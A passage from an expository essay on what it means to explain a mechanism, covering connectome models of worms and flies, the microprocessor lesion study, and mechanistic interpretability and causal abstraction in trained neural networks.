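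Wilson mentions another possible cause, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. This could explain why people who rated themselves very highly gave lower ratings the second time, but by itself it would not explain why the average falls, since low ratings should rise. Wilson also found that the effect partly lasted for a week. A more ambitious claim is that explaining a policy makes people's political views more moderate, but *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports that three preregistered attempts to reproduce this, each with 306 to 405 participants, all failed.

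Researchers still disagree about why people overestimate how well they understand things. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact, since "How does this work?" can mean either. They may also confuse their own knowledge with other people's. In Zeveney and Marsh's first experiment, people who thought that society understood a device or a disorder well tended to rate their own understanding higher, although they answered the question about society's understanding only after trying to explain the device or disorder themselves.

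Most participants in these experiments were not experts on what they were explaining, but some evidence suggests that scientists are no better at judging their own understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which people with a degree overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also takes seriously the possibility that scientists are affected.

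Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so the question is whether scientists treat them as provisional. He recommends formal models and preregistration to expose false confidence. This seems right, though limited. Hodgkin and Huxley had an excellent model and said plainly what it did not explain.

The feeling of understanding a mechanism is therefore only weak evidence that one understands it. Writing out the steps is a better test because it exposes missing ones, but it cannot show that the system uses those steps. A student could explain Jeffress's proposal perfectly, from the delay lines to the map, have no reason to lower their rating of their own understanding afterwards, and still be wrong about how a gerbil locates sounds.

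## Complete data about a system without an explanation of it

Jeffress had not recorded from any of the cells his proposal needed when he worked out how a brain could locate sounds. Researchers can also be in the opposite position, with a record of every part of a system but no explanation of how the parts do their job. This is possible with a computer chip, but nobody has yet been fully in this position with a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method has captured single impulses from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

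### A chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in several early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other people had already worked out from photographs of the silicon how its 3,510 transistors connect, and had written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated these as three behaviours of an animal.

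Engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit adds numbers using one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

They began with lesions. They forced one transistor at a time permanently on, the equivalent of damaging a single brain cell, and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped just one for 186. (These counts add up to one more than the total of 3,510.) The transistors do simple jobs such as adding two bits, and nothing about them is specific to a game, but a neuroscientist might conclude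 from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

Jonas and Kording next tested for tuning by comparing the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. But none of the five they show has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, and the relation probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

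They analysed connectivity in two ways. First, an algorithm that sorts parts by their pattern of connections found several groups in the area around three of the registers. The groups differed in function, with one storing bits and others mostly inverting signals, but they were not different cell types, because the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The second analysis used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the activity of another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it found an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

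Jonas and Kording raise the main objections to the comparison themselves. Brains are noisy, work in parallel and can often compensate for damage. They evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Brain areas may also be more specialized than regions of a chip, in which case tuning would reveal more about a neuron than about a transistor. They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic and an experimenter can do anything to it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks neuroscience mainly lacks data, but it doesn't answer the objection about specialization.

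The choice of behaviours is a more serious weakness. The same chip runs all three games, so the main reason the screen shows Donkey Kong rather than Space Invaders is the program in the cartridge, which is outside the chip. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. Carr and Konishi knew what to look for in the barn owl because Jeffress had already proposed delay lines. So the study counts against collecting data first and hoping that an analysis will find the mechanism, but much less against experiments that test a proposed mechanism.

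It also shows a limit of Baetu's simulation test. The simulator passes because it contains all the relevant parts and runs the games. But someone with only the simulator would not know that the chip contains an adder. They would first have to group the transistors correctly, which makes Franklin-Hall's problem of choosing the parts a practical one.

### The worm

The best-known case from biology is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and his colleagues published a diagram of how these neurons connect, called a connectome, which they reconstructed from electron micrographs. Yet Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour "remain incompletely described" and that the functions of many neurons are unknown.

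The diagram has still been useful. For example, Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, studied how the worm steers towards salt. They searched the connectome for routes from the neurons that sense chemicals to those that move the neck, pruned the result to a minimal circuit and built a family of models of it. These are how-possibly explanations, but the diagram rules out many others. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, features of the wiring also predict some of the organization of neural activity, particularly in the circuits for locomotion.

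People sometimes cite the worm to show that one can know everything about a nervous system and not understand it. But nobody knew everything about it. The original reconstruction had a large gap in the nerve cord along the belly, and after filling most of it, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, thought their updated diagram was only about 90% complete. More importantly, a wiring diagram omits several things that affect what a circuit does:

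- **Sign.** Micrographs show how many synapses connect two neurons, but not whether they excite or inhibit.
- **Strength.** Five synapses between one pair of neurons may have more effect than ten between another.
- **Timing.** The diagram does not give the speed at which each neuron responds.
- **Signals outside synapses.** Neurons also release molecules called neuropeptides, which diffuse to other neurons that have the right receptors. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" network, which is dense and has hubs among neurons that few people have studied.

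Modellers have had to guess these values or fit them. *Low-dimensional functionality of complex network dynamics* (2013) simulated 279 of the neurons by assuming that every connection had roughly the same conductance. It treated neurons that seemed to release the transmitter GABA as inhibitory and those that release acetylcholine or glutamate as excitatory. Changing individual values by 20% did not disrupt the network's behaviour, which suggests that small errors matter little but does not test the effect of a wrong sign. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) modelled the neurons that control crawling. It took the synaptic connections from the diagram and inferred the sign and strength of each from recorded activity.

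Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals pass between neurons, which the wiring diagram does not show. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical criteria, a signal passed between 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%. Many neurons with a direct connection in the diagram showed no reliable effect on each other.

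They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, with signs estimated from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but over all pairs R² was below zero, meaning that the predictions did worse than guessing the average response every time. Choosing the signs and strengths that fitted best improved the agreement, but it was still poor. Agreement was also poor in mutant worms that lack one of the main ways of signalling outside synapses, but it was better than in normal worms, which suggests that some of the mismatch comes from signals that no wiring diagram would show. For example, a neuron called AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY through glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides.

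The worm is therefore a poor example of complete data without an explanation, because relevant data were missing. The atlas of Randi and colleagues supplies some of them, and it predicts the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy do. But it gives the total effect of one neuron on another over all the routes between them, so it shows that a signal arrives without showing how it gets there.

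### Blue Brain and Spaun

Blue Brain and Spaun are large brain simulations that leave out opposite things. Blue Brain, which Henry Markram led, models a column of about 10,000 neurons from the part of a young rat's cortex that processes touch. It draws on about 15,000 experiments and includes the shapes and electrical properties of many types of cell, but it does not model behaviour. Spaun, from Chris Eliasmith's laboratory, has 2.5 million much simpler neurons and no molecular detail. It receives images of digits through a simulated eye and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, including copying a digit, recalling a list, counting, and completing a pattern like those in intelligence tests.

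Miłkowski argues that we can't say which of the two models is closer to complete until someone says what each is supposed to explain. Blue Brain as a whole has no clear target of explanation, since it describes a column of cortex and nobody is sure that the column has a function of its own. He regards it as an environment for building explanations. For example, researchers used it in 2013 to investigate the source of local field potentials, which are slow voltage changes that an electrode picks up from thousands of neurons at once. Neuroscientists had mostly attributed them to currents at synapses and passive return currents, but the simulation indicated that currents through active channels in the cell membrane contribute more. Once they had a specific question, the modellers could also justify leaving out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, because glia probably contribute very little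 to these voltages.

Spaun has the opposite problem, because it could be meant to explain either of two things. If the aim is to explain the eight tasks, Spaun has large gaps, such as its minimal long-term memory and an eye that never moves. If the aim is to explain how a brain switches flexibly between tasks, these gaps matter less, but it becomes relevant that Spaun does not reproduce the difficulty people have in switching away from a strongly activated task. Miłkowski adds that Spaun's designers might never have intended it to, and a critic can't tell because they did not specify the capacity precisely. Markram reportedly said that Spaun is not a model of the brain at all, a claim that is hard to assess without knowing which capacity of the brain he had in mind.

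Adding detail to either model also risks making it as hard to understand as the thing it represents. This problem is known as Bonini's paradox, after the business scholar Charles Bonini. Someone who built a perfect copy of a rat's cortex would have to explain the copy as well as the cortex. Miłkowski concludes that models of complex mechanisms have to idealize, even with unlimited computing power.

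The paradox concerns what people can grasp, so it doesn't support the stronger version people sometimes give, that a model as complex as its target explains nothing. Craver could accept the paradox and still hold that the unreadable model contains the explanation. A perfect copy would also be much easier to experiment on than a rat. Jonas and Kording could disable every transistor in turn because they had a simulator, and they call the chip's wiring diagram the crucial first step towards that simulator. A faithful copy makes an explanation easier to look for, provided that researchers have a question to investigate.

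### Predictions from the wiring of the fly

The strongest evidence that a wiring diagram can go a long way comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using the connectome of the adult fly's central brain and a prediction of which transmitter each neuron releases. All the neurons follow the same two equations:

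dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest))/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is a neuron's voltage, which rests at V_rest = −52 millivolts, and g is the drive it receives from other neurons. When a neuron fires, the drive to each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the connection is excitatory, or falls by that amount if it is inhibitory. This value is the model's only free parameter. The drive then fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, over about T = 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Because the drive fades so quickly, a single jump in drive raises the voltage by only about 16% of the jump's size. A single impulse would therefore have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, but repeated impulses add up, and at 100 impulses per second about 50 synapses are enough.

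The main test concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 impulses per second made MN9 fire in every run. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the time, but always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time, since only 14 types had any effect. Its 10 correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding this experiment.

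Some of the successes were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that they inhibit feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from extending its proboscis to very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In the antenna-cleaning circuit, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would barely activate a neuron to which it connects directly through 78 synapses. In the simulation, the same group also excites three neurons that inhibit that target, which may explain the weak response, but nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly.

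Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, set the unknown values differently, by training their model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. The model covers the fly's motion-detecting pathways and has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Cells of the same type shared values, which left 734 unknowns, such as how quickly each type responds. They repeated the training 50 times and compared the ten best models with 26 published studies. Judged by the median of the ten, the models correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to light or to dark for all 32 types where the answer was known. They also predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion.

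But the same wiring and training did not always produce the same mechanism. In the 50 models, a type of T4 cell that prefers upward motion in real flies sometimes preferred downward motion and sometimes had no preference. Models with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the video task, but only slightly, at 5.297 compared with 5.316 for models with the reversed preference. These two groups differed in whether certain cells that inhibit T4 responded to light or to dark. An experimenter who measured T4's preference could therefore rule out the wrong models and also learn something about the other cells.

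Work published in 2025 suggests how general this is. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of artificial networks with identical connections but different cell properties. They found that the connections alone often did little to determine the networks' activity, whereas recordings from a small fraction of the cells could determine it. The MICrONS consortium published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and recordings from about 75,000 neurons in the same animal. Neurons that respond to similar visual features connect more often than would be predicted from how physically close they are. Researchers now have to explain this regularity, and the map covers only a small part of a mouse's brain.

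Wiring predicts so much in the fly and so little in the worm partly because the researchers asked different questions. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response for every measured pair of neurons in the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would fire or make a difference in two fly circuits whose inputs and outputs they already knew. Shiu and colleagues also silenced neurons one at a time in their model, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, but learned much more because they were looking for the route from a particular taste to a particular muscle. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, finding out how well signals spread across the whole fly brain will require experiments that perturb neurons.

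### Which details mattered

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested which parts of the connectome their predictions needed, by withholding some of the data and retraining. Predicting whether a cell prefers light or dark required the signs of the connections, but random values were enough for the unknown cell properties and synapse strengths. Predicting that T4 and T5 respond to the direction of motion required training and a map of which individual cells connect, but not the number of synapses. Predicting which direction each type prefers required the number of synapses as well. We would expect this if completeness depends on the contrast, since "light rather than dark" and "upwards rather than downwards" have different difference-makers.

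When the researchers withheld the synapse counts, training supplied other values, so the results show only that nobody had to measure the counts. The strength of a connection may still matter. The researchers could also simplify the cells only up to a point. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and doing the same for T5, did no harm, but predictions were poor when they merged all the excitatory types into one, the inhibitory types into another and the mixed types into a third.

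Shiu and colleagues could model feeding without the shapes of the neurons or the differences between their ion channels, but the model failed where the missing details had a larger role. It did not predict that a neuron called Phantom makes flies extend their proboscis. Phantom may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to silence. The model also underestimated the effect of a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that it relies on signals the connectome doesn't show. Both fly models could leave out the differences between ion channels, but these channels are the main part of Blue Brain's answer about field potentials.

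According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a central unresolved question is which biological details a faithful brain emulation needs. They use "emulation" to mean a model that gives the same outputs as a brain for the same internal reasons. They recommend first collecting every kind of data on a few small animals to find out which kinds can be left out. That seems sensible for their purpose, because an emulation has to match a brain in situations nobody has chosen in advance. Someone who only wants to explain why a fly extends its proboscis to sugar can stop collecting data much sooner.

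## Knowing how a network learns and knowing what it has learned

Nobody has a complete record of a brain, but anyone who trains an artificial neural network has a complete record of the network. Such a network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". The calculation depends on numbers called weights. These start out random, and a training program adjusts them little by little to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The programmer can read every weight and change any of them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people nevertheless do not understand how trained networks work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

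1. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and people understand those lines.
2. After training, the network has millions of weights.
3. People can understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
4. The weights hold knowledge about the world, and most of that knowledge probably cannot be compressed.
5. So people understand how to make such a network, but not how the finished network works.
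6. Brains also learn from the world, so neuroscientists should study how brains develop and learn rather than what they have learned.

The code in the first premise is most of a training recipe. It specifies the architecture (how the calculation is laid out), the objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rule (how errors change the weights). The recipe also includes a source of data, but Lillicrap and Kording treat it separately, because nobody could take in a million labelled photographs from a description.

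### What can be compressed

Lillicrap and Kording explain compression with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has perhaps 10^1600 reasonably likely games, if a game lasts 800 moves with 100 options at each. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and any small set leaves out much that would help a player do better.

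The number of possible Go games is weak evidence that Go can't be reduced to instructions. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 1,001, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There are more than 10^260 possible games, but the first player can always win by leaving a multiple of four after each turn. Better evidence is that people have long written instructional books on Go without managing to reduce it to instructions.

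The fourth premise rests on examples like balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. Nobody could work these facts out from a principle. People recognize roughly 30,000 kinds of object and probably know something about each. Lillicrap and Kording add that networks for classifying photographs are hard to compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed versions are no easier to understand.

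A list of everything a network has learned would be long, but the procedure for using the list might still be short. Similarly, a visitor can understand how a librarian finds books without reading the books. Explaining why a network answers "rubber" rather than "wood" to a question about balloons requires the retrieval procedure and a fact or two about balloons, but not the rest of what the network has learned. Lillicrap and Kording want a description that would reproduce the network's whole performance, which is more than most questions about the network require.

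They could reply that Go has no separate list to look things up in, and that choosing a move may consist of weighing thousands of small considerations, with no short procedure underlying them. They also reject the comparison with a gas, because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. If so, there may be no coarse variable that, once known, makes the details of individual cells irrelevant. But they allow that someone may eventually find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. They suggest that a useful one would let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it.

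### One task, two explanations

A training recipe contributes to an etiological explanation of a network's capacity because it describes how the network acquired it. A constitutive explanation describes how the network does the task. *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center, shows how much the two explanations can differ. One family of these networks has the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

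With only two numbers, that means finding the smaller one. ARC's researchers wrote a network with ten weights that does this perfectly. It keeps two running values, A and B, and replaces either with zero whenever it would be negative. If the first number is x, A becomes x and B becomes −x, so one of them is always zero and A − B equals x. After the second number, y, A becomes y − x and B becomes x − y. The network scores the first position as A − B and the second as B − A, then picks the position with the higher score. If the numbers are 3 and 5, A goes from 3 to 2 while B stays at zero. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

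This completely explains how the network finds the smaller number, but it doesn't explain where the weights came from. A reader given only the ten weights could work out the same explanation without knowing whether a person or a training program had chosen them. ARC also trained a network of this size. Its weights follow nearly the same pattern, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts.

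ARC trained a network for lists of ten numbers. It has 16 running values and 432 weights, and it is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers could train similar networks whenever they liked, but they had worked out the role of only five of the 16 values. One of these roughly tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Most of the others depend on many values at once. The researchers therefore knew the training method but not most of the mechanism, the reverse of the position of the reader who had ten unexplained numbers. People can train networks they cannot explain because the program only has to measure errors and adjust weights, so nobody needs to know in advance which weights will work.

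ARC also measures whether an explanation is compact enough. The explanation must derive the network's accuracy from its weights, and the researchers count, in bits, the unpredictable facts they had to check to do so. They regard their understanding as full if the total does not exceed the bits of selection that training put into the weights. For the trained ten-weight network, the total was about 40 bits, which plausibly meets the standard. Checking a much deeper network case by case would take far more bits than its weights contain, so a list of cases would not count as understanding it.

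The larger network also shows a problem with Lillicrap and Kording's suggestion about writing networks directly. ARC's researchers wrote a network by hand with 22 running values that handles lists of ten numbers with 99% accuracy, better than the trained network. But they could not match most of the trained network's values to values in their own. Writing a network by hand shows that someone understands one way of doing the task, but the trained network may do it differently.

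The task also doesn't determine which mechanism training will produce. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts studies of networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so nine plus five is two. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that their network turned numbers into angles and combined the rotations, a method later called "Clock". Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found networks that used a different method, which they called "Pizza". Different training setups can also produce similar mechanisms. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a network with a quite different architecture also learned to add using waves of particular frequencies, which is the mathematics behind the Clock method.

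### Whether people understand the recipe

The first premise is less secure than it looks. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) reply to Lillicrap and Kording that programmers can trace the effects of a mistake in ordinary code, but cannot always do so for a mistake in a network's architecture. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that nothing about the learning process is hidden, yet describe current understanding of deep learning as "primitive". People still find training methods largely by trial and error. Each training step is simple, but the combined effect of all the steps is very hard to work out. A recipe therefore lists the causes of a capacity without showing why they produce it, so even the etiological explanation is usually incomplete.

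Researchers can fill that gap for simplified networks. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, discuss networks simple enough for mathematicians to calculate the whole course of learning. One application concerns children, who learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before narrow ones, such as roses versus daisies. In a network with two layers of weights and only linear steps, let s measure how strongly a distinction shows up in the data, and a how much of it the network has learned. Under suitable starting conditions, and with time in suitable units,

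da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Learning is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. If a starts at a₀, it reaches half its final value at time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

If a₀ is 0.001 and s is 3 for animals versus plants and 1 for roses versus daisies, the network half-learns the first distinction at about 1.3 units of time and the second at about 3.5. This explains why the network learns the broad distinction first and why it learns each one fairly suddenly. Nobody could tell either of these things from reading the code.

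Saxe and his co-authors are wary of advice like Lillicrap and Kording's. If neuroscientists only choose architectures and learning rules and then see what emerges, it is unclear how they would form testable hypotheses about a brain's mechanisms. The brain's architecture and learning rules may also not have a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording point out that human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, but that is 750 megabytes, so their argument for a compact description depends on most of it being redundant or irrelevant to the brain.

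### How one network closes a string

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain trained networks directly by finding the parts that produce a behaviour and working out what each part does. Rabiza (2026) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that this is mechanistic explanation in the philosophers' sense, since researchers break a capacity into operations, locate the parts that perform them, and sometimes rebuild the mechanism. In 2021, for example, a team at OpenAI worked out how part of an image-recognition network detects curves and then wrote a version of that part by hand.

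Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a more recent example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They studied transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, which predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) from the tokens before it. In an ordinary transformer, most parts contribute to many computations at once. Gao and colleagues made theirs easier to understand by forcing most weights to be zero during training, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models.

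They trained these models on Python code, in which a string of text can begin with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The network chooses the right mark in two steps:

- **Detecting the mark.** Two units in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind, so it indicates where the mark is. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the kind.
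- **Copying the kind.** A later component called an attention head compares the current position with every earlier token and copies information from those that match best. It uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value leads the network to predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the match is 8 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens. The head weights each token in proportion to e raised to the power of its match. The opening mark gets 2,981/(2,981 + 20), or about 99%, of the total weight, so the head copies its value almost exactly.

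The full circuit has 12 nodes, which are single units or channels, and nine connections. It performs this task almost perfectly when Gao and colleagues fix every other node at its average activity. Across a set of 20 tasks, they also found that disabling only the nodes in a task's circuit severely damaged performance.

The circuit accounts for nearly all of a very narrow behaviour. The task forces a choice between two marks, so the circuit explains why the network predicts a double mark rather than a single one, but not why it ends the string there rather than adding another word. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the explanation covers only the nine that this task uses. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

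A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and other tokens as 0, a nested list with two opening brackets scores 0.2 after 10 tokens, and a simple list with one scores 0.1. But after 40 tokens the nested list scores only 0.05, so the network should misclassify it as a simple one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete network did fail on long nested lists, as this mechanism predicts, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The researchers could not have learned this from the training recipe alone.

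These results show that trained networks can have compact descriptions, which is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's view. They expected compact models where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. Matching quotation marks is a simple task, closer to tic-tac-toe than to knowing about balloons. Forcing weights to zero makes a model less capable for its size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In ordinary models of comparable performance, the smallest circuits they could find were about 16 times larger than in the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) likewise reports that researchers can explain many single weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

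Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, largely accept Lillicrap and Kording's third premise, since they also connect understanding with compression. They add that not every compression helps, because a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. But they conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize to new cases, and they admit that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if this is false. The evidence so far supports the conjecture for small, rule-like tasks but is much weaker for large ordinary networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that researchers had explained only small fragments of these networks.

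### Testing whether a network uses an algorithm

Many published explanations are less complete than the string-closing circuit. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often find a part that affects a behaviour without describing what the part does. For example, researchers located layers of a language model that carry factual information, but intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Saying "these layers store the fact", like saying "the hippocampus encodes the event", does not explain what the part does. Vilas and colleagues recommend using Marr's levels, so that researchers first propose a sequence of operations and then look for the parts that carry them out.

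Causal abstraction gives researchers an exact way to test such a proposal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task used in research on children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. A simple algorithm for the task uses two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second pair does. It answers yes if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

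Suppose the first pair is two circles and the second is a star and a moon. B₁ is "same", B₂ is "different", and the answer is no. If we replace B₁ with its value from another trial, in which the first pair was a circle and a square, both variables are "different" and the algorithm's answer changes to yes. If a network uses this algorithm, copying the activity that supposedly carries B₁ from that trial into the original one should also change the network's answer to yes. Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

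The general requirement is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. ω maps i to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The equation requires that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that. In practice, researchers usually report how often the two agree. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), a network had to compare two numbers, and interventions on a single direction in its activity had the predicted effect 96% of the time.

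The variables of an algorithm often correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of many units, rather than to particular units. This was true of the network that Geiger and colleagues describe for the matching task. They found B₁ and B₂ only after rotating the axes they used to describe its activity. So the test depends on which translations researchers allow.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They also obtained perfect scores with language models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, which was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", so the scores came from the translation. This is a version of Franklin-Hall's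 problem, since a causal test is not enough if one can choose the parts freely. Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some appear not to. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler translations were enough later in training, so the complexity of the translation may be evidence about what a network has learned.

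Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that even a contrived translation shows that a network implements an algorithm, but they deny that such a translation is always a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do with untested inputs or after more training, and a translation that fits only the tested inputs doesn't help them predict either. Geiger and colleagues therefore think researchers also need to understand how the network learns, because that affects how it will treat new cases.

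Studying how a network learns can therefore help explain what it has learned, but it does not replace an account of the mechanism. Researchers can also test directly whether a proposed mechanism extends to new cases. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports such a test on Llama, a family of language models from Meta. The researchers used addition problems to find patterns of activity that represent numbers, then altered the same patterns while the model answered questions about cyclic concepts. The answers shifted towards the numbers the researchers had put in, although they had used none of these questions to find the patterns.

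## Why explaining a capacity is not the same as predicting

Someone may be able to explain a capacity but not predict it, or predict it but not explain it. The two abilities are easy to confuse because researchers often test an explanation by what it predicts. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted from their bracket-counting circuit that the network would fail on long nested lists, and it did.

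Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat explanation and prediction as having the same logical structure. They discuss a mercury thermometer dipped in hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises, because the glass warms and expands first, and the mercury then expands more than the glass. They deduce this from the starting conditions and general laws about heat. The same deduction explains the event if made afterwards and predicts it if made beforehand. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, also gives deductive explanations and predictions the same structure.

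In philosophy, the symmetry thesis is the view that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

### Predictions that explain nothing

If storms regularly follow a sharp fall in the barometer, a sailor can predict a storm in the form Hempel required of an explanation, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. A drop in air pressure helps cause both the barometer's fall and the storm.

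The flagpole example has no such common cause. When the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow of 10/tan 40°, or about 11.9 metres. This calculation explains the shadow's length. But we can also use the same geometry and solar angle to deduce from the 11.9-metre shadow that the pole is 10 metres tall. The second deduction is just as reliable, yet nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow. Salmon argued that the causal process runs from the pole to the shadow, because the pole blocks the sunlight before it reaches the ground. Sawing off the top of the pole would shorten the shadow, but the pole stays the same height when its shadow lengthens every evening.

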